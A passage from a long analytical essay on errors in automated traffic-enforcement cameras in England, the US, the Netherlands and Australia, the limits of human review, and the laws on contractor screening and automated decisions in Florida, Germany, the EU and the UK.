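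Reports disagree on how many cameras the withdrawal of type approval removes from use. Auto Express writes that the fault affected 154 of 400 HADECS3X cameras and that the rest remain in operation. Ames believes that only 154 HADECS3X cameras exist. His account fits the withdrawal better, because it applies to every camera of a model.

### Legally parked cars in New York

In 2024, cameras on New York's buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets for blocking bus lanes and stops. More than 870 went to legally parked cars. The others may have included real obstructions, but the cameras were still in a test phase that should not have produced any fines, according to heise online's *Public transport AI in New York incorrectly shows hundreds of parking violations*. The 870 tickets are therefore the clearer measure of how often the system accused innocent drivers.

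The MTA blamed programming errors, which it said it had corrected. Nobody had to pay, and drivers who already had would get their money back. Hayden AI, which supplies the cameras, says its system can locate a parked car to within a few centimetres. But the system can locate a car correctly and still wrongly flag it for an offence if it treats a legal space as part of a bus lane or stop.

The MTA's rule that two buses must observe a stationary vehicle fails for the same reason. The second bus confirms that the car has not moved, but if both buses use the same wrong information about the kerb, both will produce the same error, as in the case of one driver who received ten tickets.

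Officials did not explain convincingly what the human reviewers had done. An MTA spokesperson said a person was supposed to check and confirm each case before a fine went out, but heise online found no answer to how the tickets got past this check. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) reports that the MTA claimed its staff were reviewing the cases. The transit agency for Alameda and Contra Costa counties in California made the same claim after it sent $110 tickets to some drivers who had parked legally, away from a bus stop.

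If reviewers did look at the New York cases, they might have caught some of the mistakes, because the spaces had ordinary parking markings and a wide enough view of the kerb could have shown a sign. But a reviewer who saw only the car, the plate and a location labelled as a bus stop would have had no reason to object. The available accounts do not establish which view the reviewers had, so the New York cases are weaker evidence about human judgement than the English case.

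### A school camera outside its hours

The school-zone cameras in Alexandria, Virginia, are meant to work only while warning lights flash at the start and end of the school day. A programming fault that lasted from 18 August to 26 February caused the camera outside Francis C. Hammond Middle School to issue tickets at other times too. The police dismissed 115 tickets and promised automatic refunds, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria police to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error*.

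In this case, a reviewer with the school's actual timetable could have caught the error fairly easily by noticing a ticket from the middle of the morning, because tickets show the time. But a reviewer who assumes that the camera switches itself on and off correctly has no reason to check the time, and one who checks it against the camera's own settings will find that the two match.

The police did not say how many tickets the camera issued in the period, but it issued 6,977 in an earlier six months, from October 2023 to March 2024. At that rate, the 115 wrong tickets were fewer than one in 50. The department audited the city's other 11 school-zone cameras and found no problems. It plans regular audits, independent verification and written confirmation whenever a schedule changes. Written confirmation is the cheapest of these measures and would catch a mistake before the first ticket goes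 out, provided that somebody compares it with the school's request.

### Parking facts outside the photograph

Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which drive along a street, read the plates of parked vehicles and check for a payment or permit that matches each plate. A photograph of a van without a parking ticket may be accurate, but it does not show that the driver is making a delivery to a shop. A disabled parking permit may be on the dashboard, out of the camera's view, or may belong to a passenger instead of the car.

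The Dutch data protection authority found that more than 10% of scan-car fines were unjust, according to the OECD's *Dutch AI-Powered Parking Scanners Issue Hundreds of Thousands of Wrongful Fines*. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, puts the number of unjust fines at over 500,000 a year and says that vulnerable people suffer most. These figures imply roughly five million scan-car fines a year in total. The OECD attributes the errors to software that cannot assess the circumstances.

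The 10% figure warrants caution because the OECD entry does not explain whether the authority counted successful objections or re-examined a sample of fines, as the engineers did in Baltimore. The entry also includes no reply from the municipalities.

Scan car errors also require different corrections from those of the English cameras. National Highways could repair one link between signs and cameras. A municipality can correct its permit register, but no register will show that a driver has stopped to unload furniture. To find that out, the municipality would have to send an inspector to the vehicle, check again after a reasonable loading time, or get an explanation from the driver before the fine becomes final.

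### Why another reviewer does not help

Unlike a blurred photograph, which may mislead one reviewer about one driver, a wrong setting produces the same error for every vehicle it applies to until someone corrects it. The resulting files are consistent with each other.

The reviewer in an earlier example accepted 90% of real offences and 5% of false flags. The 5% applies only when something in the file shows the mistake. If a car does 48 mph where the limit is 50, but the file gives the limit as 40, the case looks like a real offence, and the reviewer will accept it 90% of the time. Two such reviewers, working independently, would both accept two or three of 1,000 ordinary false flags, but 810 of 1,000 flags based on the wrong limit.

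A third reviewer would cut the 810 wrongful fines to 729, but only by rejecting a tenth of all images that appear to show an offence. Fines for real offences would also fall by a tenth, so the share of fines that are wrongful would stay the same. In the terms of the face-matching experiment, d′ is zero for these cases. More training or time per image cannot raise it, because the images lack the information that would distinguish the innocent drivers.

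An audit can fail in the same way. Queensland's weekly comparison of the software's results with human assessments would show full agreement if both relied on the same wrong setting. People can detect the error only by comparing the file with information from another source, such as the dashcam footage in the M5 case.

### Checks on the rule itself

The most direct remedy is to show the reviewer the rule as the driver saw it. A speed camera's evidence file could include a photograph of the electronic sign, a school-zone picture could include the warning lights, and a bus video could include the nearest parking sign. The reviewer would then have two independent statements of the rule and could reject any case where they differed.

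For variable limits, a single picture of the sign is not enough. A driver travelling at 50 mph who reads the sign 200 metres before the camera takes about nine seconds to reach the camera, and the limit may change in that time. The file has to show what the sign displayed during those seconds. A time-stamped log from the sign can show this, and a computer can check every flag against the log before a person sees the case.

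The log must record what the sign displayed, because a log of the instructions sent to it would not show whether the sign received one late or failed to carry it out. The clocks in the sign and the camera must also agree closely, since an error of several seconds could clear a guilty driver or incriminate an innocent one.

An agency that cannot achieve this accuracy could discard every flag recorded within a minute before or after a sign change. With 20 changes a day, it would lose at most 40 minutes of enforcement, or 2.8% of the day. It would probably miss more than 2.8% of real offences, because limits tend to change when the road is busy. That loss would still be much smaller than the one in England, where the authorities cancelled whole categories of cases and then withdrew the cameras.

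Drivers may not be able to make the comparison themselves. In *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that National Highways could refuse, on law-enforcement grounds, a request for sign and camera information about a particular place, date and time on the A1. The decision is dated 16 December 2025, the day Lightwood told Parliament about the fault.

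Roadside tests can find a wrong setting before it affects anyone, but they have to target the conditions that cause the error. If a test car triggered an English camera 500 times in ordinary conditions, and each activation had the observed one-in-2,300 chance of being wrong, there would be an 80% chance of seeing no error. Engineers would do better to switch the sign from 50 to 40 and back within a few seconds while a car passes at 48. For a school camera, they could drive past too fast for the school limit just after the lights go off. For a bus camera, they could park a car in each legal bay along the route and check whether the software flags it. They should repeat the tests after every software upgrade, timetable change or alteration to the road.

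Alerts on sudden jumps in volume are easy to set up and would suit a fault like New York's, where several buses flagged the same cars day after day. If one block produces far more flags than usual, or one stationary car collects several, an agency could hold back the batch until somebody has visited the street.

Such an alert would probably have missed the other two faults. Each affected English camera averaged about 27 activations a day, and that count would vary by about five from day to day by chance. The fault added about one wrong activation per camera every 12 weeks. The Alexandria fault added 115 tickets over six months, at a camera that had issued nearly 7,000 in an earlier period of about the same length.

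To find small faults, the agency has to look at when flags occur. A school camera should produce none outside school hours, so even one is a warning if the agency checks it against the school's own timetable. On a motorway, flags should become less common when the limit rises from 40 to 50, because drivers between those speeds are now within the law. If a camera keeps flagging drivers at 45 or 48 in the seconds after the limit rises, it is probably still using the old one. Nobody could see this from a single file, but an analyst with the sign logs and a few months of flags from all 154 cameras could have looked for it.

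## What the law requires of the human decision

The English police officers who relied on the wrong speed limits had full legal power to decide whether to prosecute, but no means of checking the limit. Different laws cover these two sides of the decision. Traffic and police laws set out who may decide that an offence occurred. Data-protection laws restrict decisions that a machine has in effect made alone, even if a person signed them.

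### The Hollywood ruling

Florida law has allowed cities to enforce red lights with cameras since 2010. Only police officers and trained traffic infraction enforcement officers may issue a citation, which is the formal charge. The law also states that it does not prohibit a city's employee or agent from conducting a "review of information" from the camera beforehand. Years of litigation followed over how much of the work done by a private company counts as "review".

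The city of Hollywood hired American Traffic Solutions (ATS), an Arizona company. ATS looked at the recordings first and sent those it thought showed an offence to a city officer, who watched each one and clicked "Accept" if she agreed. ATS's computers then posted a notice of violation to the owner. If the owner did not respond in time, the computers produced a citation that the officer never saw, added her signature and badge number, and sent the data to the court.

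Eric Arem received a citation and asked for a trial, and the county court dismissed the case. In *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem*, a three-judge appeal panel upheld the dismissal (Klingensmith, 2014). The judges objected mainly to the contract, under which ATS decided whether the images were good enough to prove a violation and had to stop processing those that were not. ATS therefore controlled which cases the officer saw. In the judges' view, the officer "merely acquiesces" in the company's decision, and the citation was void from the start because the city had no authority to hand over that much police power.

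The facts support the first point better than the second. Klingensmith also quotes the county court's finding that the officer clicked only after watching the video and concluding that there had been a violation. The judgment gives no evidence that she accepted cases without looking, and doesn't state how many she rejected. The judges seem to have inferred her acquiescence from the company's control over what reached her screen.

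### The same company in Aventura

Luis Torres Jimenez turned right on red at a junction in Aventura where signs prohibited it. He did not deny this, but argued that the city had given ATS too much power. The county judge considered himself bound by the Hollywood ruling and dismissed the citation. Another appeal court, Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, reversed the dismissal in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016).

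Each month ATS sorted about 5,000 of Aventura's recordings into a queue for the police and about 3,000 into a second database, which officers did not review for citations. ATS staff checked whether the camera had misfired, whether the plate was legible and whether the light was red. They then compared two photographs and a 12-second video with guidelines the city had adopted. For example, a car had to be behind the painted stop line when the light was red. For right turns on red, the guidelines told staff to forward cases in which the driver did not stop and a sensor in the road recorded more than 15 mph.

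Staff also had to forward doubtful cases and any situation the guidelines did not cover. Their motto, "when in doubt, send it out", was almost the reverse of the Dutch officers' motto, but the two are compatible because an officer who receives a doubtful case from the contractor can still resolve the doubt in the driver's favour.

The appeal judges accepted the arrangement because it met four conditions. The contract, the guidelines and actual practice left the company almost no discretion, and close calls went to the police. An officer decided whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe an offence had occurred. That officer was identifiable, carried out a full professional review and did not simply go along with the company.

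| | Hollywood | Aventura |
|---|---|---|
| Company's task | Decide whether images are sufficient to prove a violation | Hold back images that clearly fail to show one |
| City's sorting rules | None mentioned in the judgment | Written guidelines |
| Doubtful images | No rule mentioned | Forwarded to police |
| Images held back | Never sent to the city | Kept, with reasons that a sergeant periodically reviews |
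| Officer's part | Watches the recording and clicks "Accept" | Examines the photographs and video and clicks "Accept" |
| Officer sees the finished citation | No | No |
| Share of reviewed cases approved | Not given | 65% to 70% |

### What separates the two cases

The officers did much the same thing in both cities, so the click cannot distinguish the cases. The contracts differed only because Aventura had deleted a passage from its 2008 contract in July 2010, just after the state law took effect. The judges later condemned the same passage in Hollywood's contract. New contract wording does not by itself change what a reviewer does at the screen.

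The guidelines are a more substantial difference, since they replaced a judgement about guilt with observations that almost anyone would make the same way. The distinction was not always clear, however. One guideline told ATS to forward a vehicle with a trailer "if the video supports violation", and another required "sufficient evidence of the violation". The Florida Third District Court of Appeal upheld both because an ATS supervisor and the police sergeant testified that these phrases referred only to visible facts, such as whether the vehicle had crossed the line. Hollywood may have had similar practices that nobody presented to the court.

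The approval rate is the best evidence that Aventura's officers made their own decisions. They rejected roughly 1,500 to 1,750 cases a month after the company had already removed 3,000, which officers who merely acquiesced would not have done. But the rate does not show that the citations they approved were correct, and a stricter contractor would have raised it even if the officers were no more careful.

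Florida's reasoning is also easier to apply to a red-light camera than to a phone camera. A contractor can check whether a tyre has reached a painted line without deciding the case. A phone-camera case often depends entirely on whether the dark rectangle in a driver's hand is a phone, and no written rule makes that a clerical question. If Florida judged a phone camera by the Aventura conditions, contractor screening like Victoria's could screen out only images that plainly show no offence.

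### The Florida Supreme Court

The appeal judges in the Aventura case had accepted that the Hollywood case was correctly decided on its own facts. In 2016 Judge Wallace, writing for a third appeal court in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, disagreed with the Hollywood ruling outright, so Florida's appeal courts were in conflict. The Florida Supreme Court settled the conflict in Aventura's favour in 2018. By then Jimenez no longer argued that the city had unlawfully delegated police power. He argued instead that "review" meant only checking that images were complete and usable, and that a city with its own sorting rules violated the requirement that traffic law be uniform across the state.

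The court rejected both arguments. The statute describes two kinds of turn that do not count as offences and immediately afterwards allows agents to review the images, which suggested that agents could check for those turns. A city may therefore use a contractor to review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". The court held that Aventura's arrangement, with its written guidelines, was lawful, and disapproved the Hollywood ruling where it conflicted with this decision.

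In *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida, etc*, all seven justices agreed on the result, but only three fully supported the main opinion. Two others joined a separate opinion by Justice Canady, who considered the details of the relationship with the contractor unimportant. He thought a city may have a contractor screen images in any way it likes, as long as only an officer issues the citation. Whether a Florida city needs guidelines at all is therefore less certain than the main opinion implies.

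On Canady's reading, an officer with the right appointment who accepted every case would satisfy the law, unless issuing a citation implies some attention. The Florida Third District Court of Appeal's four conditions protect drivers better because they cover how the officer reaches the decision. County judges who hear contested citations can ask an officer about that process, as they did in both cases.

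Judge Wells of the appeal court made a different argument for contractor screening, which the Florida Supreme Court quoted with approval. She argued that discarding an image may let an offender escape but does not wrong the drivers who receive citations, just as a speeding driver cannot complain that the police failed to stop others. She is right that discarding images does not itself cause wrongful fines, but it affects which mix of cases the officer sees and therefore what the officer expects to find. Discarded images are also the best record of a camera that keeps making the same mistake. Aventura kept its discarded images, with the reasons for discarding them, so that an officer could check them, while Hollywood never received its discarded images.

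In March 2026, a Broward County judge threw out a red-light camera citation because Florida's law shifts the burden of proof to vehicle owners, according to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026).

### Frankfurt and the ban on private screening

German courts have been stricter about the use of private companies. On 6 November 2019 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court, the highest court for such cases in the state of Hesse, held that a speed measurement was inadmissible because private parties had taken part in it. Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch private Dienstleister* (2020) reports that the court considered it unlawful for authorities to lease measuring staff from companies. A district administrator who lacked the necessary powers could not make the arrangement lawful by officially appointing a company's employee.

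In January 2020 the court extended this reasoning to parked cars. Frankfurt had been using agency workers to check for parking offences. According to Rahn's (2020) question to Hesse's parliament, *Überwachung von Parkverstößen durch private Dienstleister*, the court treated punishing such offences as part of the state's monopoly on force, which only public bodies may exercise.

Hesse's current rules, set out in Polizei Hessen's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch örtliche Ordnungsbehörden und Polizeibehörden* (2025), allow a municipality to rent cameras from a company, but only qualified auxiliary police officers may operate them. The people who evaluate the measurements must work within the municipal administration and follow its instructions. They may not also own or work for a traffic-enforcement company. Only public employees may decide whether and how to pursue an offence, and a certificate in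 the measurement record must confirm that nobody else took part.

In Hesse, the company is not even allowed to withhold images that it considers useless as evidence. ATS withheld 3,000 such recordings a month in Aventura, and Jenoptik withholds them in Victoria. Hesse also bans payment based on measurement results, which removes the company's financial interest in the number of fines.

Under the rules, the public employee decides both whether the driver broke the limit and whether to pursue the case. Authorities have discretion over each case but must be able to give objective reasons for how they use it. They may drop a case if the photographs are unsuitable or if investigating would be disproportionate to the offence. They should normally take no action if the excess is less than 5 km/h after deducting the measurement tolerance.

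Approaches vary within Germany. Bavaria's rules, published by Gesetze Bayern, allow a municipality to use a private partner's staff to operate the equipment and to involve private parties in evaluating the films, subject to conditions.

Hesse's decree bans preselection by the private service provider but does not address a threshold built into the equipment. A company that supplies a phone camera also supplies the program that discards most images, and the program's threshold can keep far more cases from the public employee than any human screener could. A municipality that wants the decision to be its own would need to set that threshold itself, much as Aventura chose its stop line.

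The Frankfurt and Hollywood courts each released a driver because the wrong people had taken part in the decision. Neither ruling depended on whether the driver was innocent or how accurate the evidence was.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine has legal effects. One of the right's three exceptions allows such decisions if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights and interests.

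The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers the work of police and other competent authorities in detecting and prosecuting criminal offences. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them. That law must at least give the person affected a right to have a human intervene.

Whether the GDPR or the Directive applies to a traffic fine depends on the authority and the nature of the offence. In a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points, the EU's Court of Justice held that traffic offences can count as criminal under EU law even where the member state classifies them as administrative. A phone fine from the Dutch police therefore probably falls under the rules implementing the Directive. Germany's federal data-protection act expressly puts regulatory offences under the same rules as crimes. A municipal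 parking charge with no criminal character is more likely to fall under the GDPR.

In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data-protection authorities explained that imposing speeding fines purely on camera evidence is automated decision-making, even without any profile of the driver. They also consider a decision solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

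These laws do not require a confirming officer everywhere. A country may allow fully automatic fines if it passes a suitable law with safeguards. Where national law requires an officer, as in Hesse, the data-protection rules add little as long as the officer really decides. They matter most when an authority claims human confirmation but its reviewers accept everything and no law permits automatic fines.

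### Does the SCHUFA ruling reach confirmed fines?

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a decision can be automated even if a person takes the final step. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

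The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A traffic flag resembles the credit score in that a private company's software often produces it and an official acts on it, but the resemblance is weak for phone cameras. In Victoria and Queensland, only about 4% of flags lead to fines, so a flag does not usually determine the outcome. Reviewers can also judge the photograph for themselves, whereas the lender saw only a score.

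The argument is stronger in speeding cases, because an officer will normally accept the reading if the plate and vehicle are clear. An authority could reply that a calibrated instrument measures what happened, while SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person. The difference is real, but Article 22 covers automated processing in general and does not require a prediction.

The SCHUFA ruling therefore probably does not apply to fines from phone cameras when reviewers examine the pictures and often reject them. It could apply to a scheme in which officers confirm nearly every case by relying on a figure they cannot check. Where the Law Enforcement Directive applies, a court would first have to extend the ruling to that directive, because SCHUFA concerned only the GDPR. Even if the ruling applied, the fine would be lawful if national law authorised automatic decisions and provided the safeguards.

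### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026.

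Two parallel sets of provisions govern automated decisions. One, in the UK's version of the GDPR, would normally cover civil penalties such as a council's bus-lane charge. The other covers police and other law-enforcement bodies, and so applies to speeding cases. Both relaxed the earlier law, so organisations may now take significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, provided that they tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

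The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, weigh and interpret it, and consider all available information and any other relevant factors. The ICO began revising its guidance after Parliament passed the Act.

England's variable speed limits are difficult to assess under this test. Police officers could reject a case but apparently could not check the speed limit. A court might find their involvement meaningful regarding the vehicle but not the limit, yet the statutory test applies to the decision as a whole.

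Whether the human involvement was meaningful would make only a limited difference to drivers. If it was not, the police would have to offer them information, a chance to respond and human intervention. But drivers can already dispute a speeding allegation in court, and a second reviewer with the same file would also have missed the wrong speed limit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A phone detector trained on labelled pictures counts as AI under the Act, but a conventional speed camera that compares a radar reading with a fixed threshold may not.

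The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention traffic-enforcement cameras. It includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, but an enforcement camera is used to penalise drivers after an offence, not to control traffic. It also includes software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, but a phone detector finds possible evidence rather than evaluating its reliability. The biometric entries are also a poor fit as long as the system looks for a phone or a seat belt and does not identify the driver by face.

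It is less clear whether the entry on profiling in the detection of criminal offences applies. The EU's legal definition of profiling includes automated analysis of a person's behaviour, and holding a phone is behaviour. But the definition concerns evaluating someone's personal aspects, and recognising one act in one photograph seems closer to detecting an event. A system that used drivers' records over many journeys to decide whom to watch would be much more likely to count as profiling.

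Most phone and seatbelt cameras are therefore probably not high-risk, though a court or official guidance could interpret profiling more broadly. If a camera qualifies under this list, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July 2026.

For systems that qualify, the Act describes human oversight in more detail than most traffic laws. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Authorities that use the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately. This is stricter than the Dutch police check when a second officer sees only what the first has accepted.

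### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority can oversee the machine. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict fully automatic decisions, some emphasise a person's discretion to override the machine, and some require meaningful human input.

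He argues first that people are generally bad at the task these policies give them. Research on automation shows that they defer to wrong advice, override correct advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. He then argues that a policy that relies on them anyway makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the human reviewer, and can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong, so the people who chose and designed the system avoid responsibility.

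The MTA's response to its mistaken bus-lane tickets fits the second step, because the agency cited the human check without explaining how the mistakes had got past it. In Baltimore, an officer's approval gave the tickets an official appearance that many did not deserve.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before it adopts one, and show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine this justification, and a democratic process should approve or reject it. For a camera that detects drivers using phones, the agency would have to test reviewers on realistic cases with known answers and publish how many false flags they accepted before it issued the first fine.

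Green's first step is arguably too general for this subject. Victoria's reviewers, for example, reject most of the flags they see. His objection is much stronger for errors the picture does not show, and for plates and speed readings that reviewers have learned to trust. A law that requires only "human review" does not distinguish between these situations.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), pointing out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for several reasons besides correcting errors. A person can also take responsibility, give reasons, or treat the individual with respect. On this view, Florida has grounds to require an officer even if the officer catches few mistakes, because a driver can hold that officer to account. But a named officer provides little accountability if the evidence file hides the facts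 that mattered. Crootof and her colleagues also warn that people are unlikely to succeed in these roles unless the system's designers equip them to.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and asks how to design institutions with that in mind. He draws on the way democracies constrain officials through duties to give reasons, shared decisions and outside review. Like Green, he wants someone to check the overseers, but Green would keep the system out of use until there is evidence that the oversight works, while Laux concentrates on making imperfect oversight safer. Cameras already issue hundreds of thousands of fines, so they need both evidence that the oversight works and safeguards for when it fails.

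### Authority, information, time and freedom to reject

These laws and arguments have different purposes, but they point to similar conditions for a decision to count as the officer's own. The most explicit condition is authority. Florida and Hesse both reserve the decision for officials with a particular legal position, and the European guidelines require someone who can change the result. Many disputes are about the official's appointment, perhaps because courts can easily check it.

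Information is harder to check, because a court has to know both what the officer saw and what the officer should have seen. The Hollywood judges objected to a company controlling the supply of images. Under the European and British guidance, reviewers should consider all the relevant data, which for a variable speed limit would include a record of the sign. An officer can therefore decide one element of the offence while the machine determines another.

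None of these laws sets a minimum review time, and their other conditions mean little without one. Aventura's sergeant testified that officers would be overwhelmed if they had to review every recording. At one minute each, the 5,000 recordings that reached them each month would have taken about 83 hours, and the 3,000 that ATS held back would have added 50. A single officer approving Baltimore's 1,900 tickets a day would have had about 15 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If an agency cannot say how many people share such a workload, its claim that each case receives a full review is hard to assess.

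An officer's freedom to reject a case depends on incentives and effort as well as on having the option. An officer who must explain every rejection but no approvals, or who must meet a target number of fines, has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Hesse addresses part of this problem by banning payment by results for companies. The Dutch software slightly favours the driver, because an officer can reject a photograph with one click but needs at least seven more to pass an accepted case to a colleague.

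## Challenging a fine

If the confirming officer misses a mistake, the driver is the next person who can find it. Drivers know things that no reviewer could find in the evidence file, such as what they were holding or what they had told a passenger to do. To challenge a fine, they must meet a deadline, and in Western Australia they must also do so before paying.

### What payment closes off

Western Australia's Department of Transport issues the state's camera fines. Recipients have 28 days to request a review by the department or a court hearing, according to Legal Aid WA's *Infringement notices*. Before choosing, they can log in and look at the pictures in more detail.

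A driver who pays even the first instalment can no longer request a review, go to court, name another driver or dispute the demerit points, according to WA Department of Transport's *Traffic infringements*. The pictures also disappear from the website after payment, so a driver who pays quickly and later hears that others have won similar cases cannot check the evidence there.

Checking the camera images can help a driver challenge a fine. *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026) describes a man who was fined about A$400 for holding a phone on a motorway in New South Wales. He looked at the images online and recognised the supposed phone as his sunglasses case. The authority dropped the fine after he sent it photographs of the case and of the phone holder on his air vent.

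Other pictures are harder to dispute. In *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026), Milly Bartlett of Perth said that strong sunlight had made her seatbelt look white, so it blended into her top in the black-and-white image. She faced a fine of A$550 and eight demerit points, double the usual number because it was the summer holiday period. The state promises at least two adjudicators, so if she is right, at least two people missed the belt.

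According to WA Department of Transport's *Traffic Infringement Notice*, the person responsible for a vehicle is presumed to have been driving, so an owner who was not driving has to identify the driver before the due date. If naming the driver would expose someone to family violence, the owner can ask for a review instead. Drivers cannot pass a fine for a passenger's seatbelt to the passenger by nominating them, because the law holds the driver responsible. The state's Road Safety Commission is considering whether passengers should receive those fines, according to *‘Prove it’*.

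### Asking the same authority to look again

In an internal review, an official from the department that issued the fine assesses the image again. The official knows that colleagues have already confirmed the offence, which makes an independent judgement harder. But the driver's letter may include evidence that was missing from the file, such as the photograph of the sunglasses case. No formal burden of proof applies at this stage, but in practice the driver has to find the evidence.

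The main burden of challenging a fine is the time it takes. Lam Giang reports in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* that Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker in Western Australia, received four notices because a client repeatedly misused the seatbelt. She could have lost her licence. The department withdrew three of the notices, but she waited more than two months instead of the promised six weeks.

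A review may consider why a driver committed an offence rather than whether they did. Under SA Police's *Withdrawing Expiation Notices* (2021), South Australian police can withdraw a notice for a trifling offence, such as one committed for compelling humanitarian or safety reasons. In the Australian Capital Territory, an application that questions the evidence or the camera's accuracy is likely to go straight to the Magistrates Court, according to AustLII's *Traffic, Parking and Traffic Camera Fines*. A driver there who committed no offence would therefore probably have to go to court, while one with a good excuse may be able to settle the matter by letter.

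Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer whom the Australian press often quotes on these cameras, says reviews usually succeed only for drivers with a clean record over ten years. He also calls the cameras "notoriously unreliable" at detecting phones. His examples of wallets, glasses cases and battery packs mistaken for phones are plausible, but he earns fees from contested cases and mainly sees drivers who dispute their fines. He does not say how many fines were correct, so his examples do not show how often the cameras are wrong. Western Australia's review figures also look much better for drivers than his account suggests.

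### Western Australia's withdrawals

Between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, Western Australia issued 53,890 seatbelt fines from its new cameras. Drivers requested 3,381 reviews, and the department withdrew 2,043 fines, or 3.8% of the total, according to WhichCar. About 60% of requests therefore succeeded.

Critics usually cite the 60%, and the government cites the 3.8%. As with the Greek objections, neither figure measures the share of fines that were wrongful. The 60% covers only drivers who challenged their fines, and they were probably surer of their case than those who didn't. The 3.8% is calculated as if all 50,509 unchallenged fines were correct.

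Both figures also include fines withdrawn out of leniency. The notices took time to arrive, and some drivers had committed the same offence several times before they opened the first one. Steven Shaw of Perth received four fines in two months because his passenger wore her belt improperly on the freeway. The penalties came to more than A$2,000 and 20 demerit points, according to 9News' *Millions of Dollars in AI Camera Fines Wiped* (2026). The department withdrew all but the first, which he planned to contest in court. If he asked for a review of all four, his success rate was 75%, even if the department found no mistake in any of the pictures.

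By a rough calculation, the published totals are compatible with rates of wrongful fines as far apart as 1% and 11%. The rate is 1% if 1,500 of the withdrawals were for repeated fines, the other 543 were for errors, and everyone wrongly fined asked for a review. It is 11%, or about 6,170 fines, if only 500 withdrawals were for repeated fines and only one in four wrongly fined drivers asked for a review.

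The department says that 99% of infringements were issued correctly, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* (2026). If this applies to the seatbelt fines, the department regards about 540 of them as mistakes and most of the withdrawals as leniency, much as in the lower estimate. The article does not explain how the department calculated the 99%. Unless somebody re-examined fines that drivers had not challenged, the figure, like the 3.8%, leaves out any mistakes among them.

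### The minister and his critics

Reece Whitby, the minister for police and road safety, called it "a system that works" (Bunch, *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*). He argued that the low share of withdrawals showed the vast majority of fines were accurate, and that the high success rate showed drivers with a grievance got a fair hearing. He also said that most people accept the fine because they realise they did wrong (Ho, 2026, *'Outrageous Mess'*).

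That last inference is weak, since innocent drivers may also pay to avoid the trouble. Whitby has better evidence that the cameras changed behaviour. The cameras led to 114,000 seatbelt cautions during an eight-month trial without penalties, or about 14,000 a month. Afterwards, there were about 8,500 fines a month. This drop is evidence that the cameras deter offences, but it does not show whether individual fines were accurate.

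Most of the public criticism concerns fairness rather than image recognition. Ross Taylor, who started a campaign group in Perth, claims that about 90% of the people caught in the trial were wearing a belt and that a passenger had only moved the sash. No published count supports his percentage. He wanted warnings for such cases and accuses the government of preferring the revenue. His complaint would still apply if the software and the reviewers had judged every picture correctly, because it concerns which offences deserve a fine of A$550. Whitby has expressed sympathy for drivers who have to watch the road and not their passengers, but he expects a review of penalties to last until 2027.

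### A correct picture and an innocent driver

In January 2026, Queensland magistrate Kerry Magee heard the case of Hugo Burton, a 22-year-old software engineer. Burton had been giving a colleague a lift when the colleague slipped his seatbelt under his arm. The standard penalty was A$1,251 and four points, according to *Harnessing AI*, an article on Queensland's fines for passengers' seatbelts. Burton represented himself and argued that he could not safely keep checking his passenger on a busy freeway.

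Magee agreed and dismissed the fine because she found that the prosecution had not excluded the possibility that Burton "honestly and reasonably believed" the belt was properly fastened. McArthur's report draws on a recording of the hearing, which makes this the best documented of the Australian cases that drivers won in 2026.

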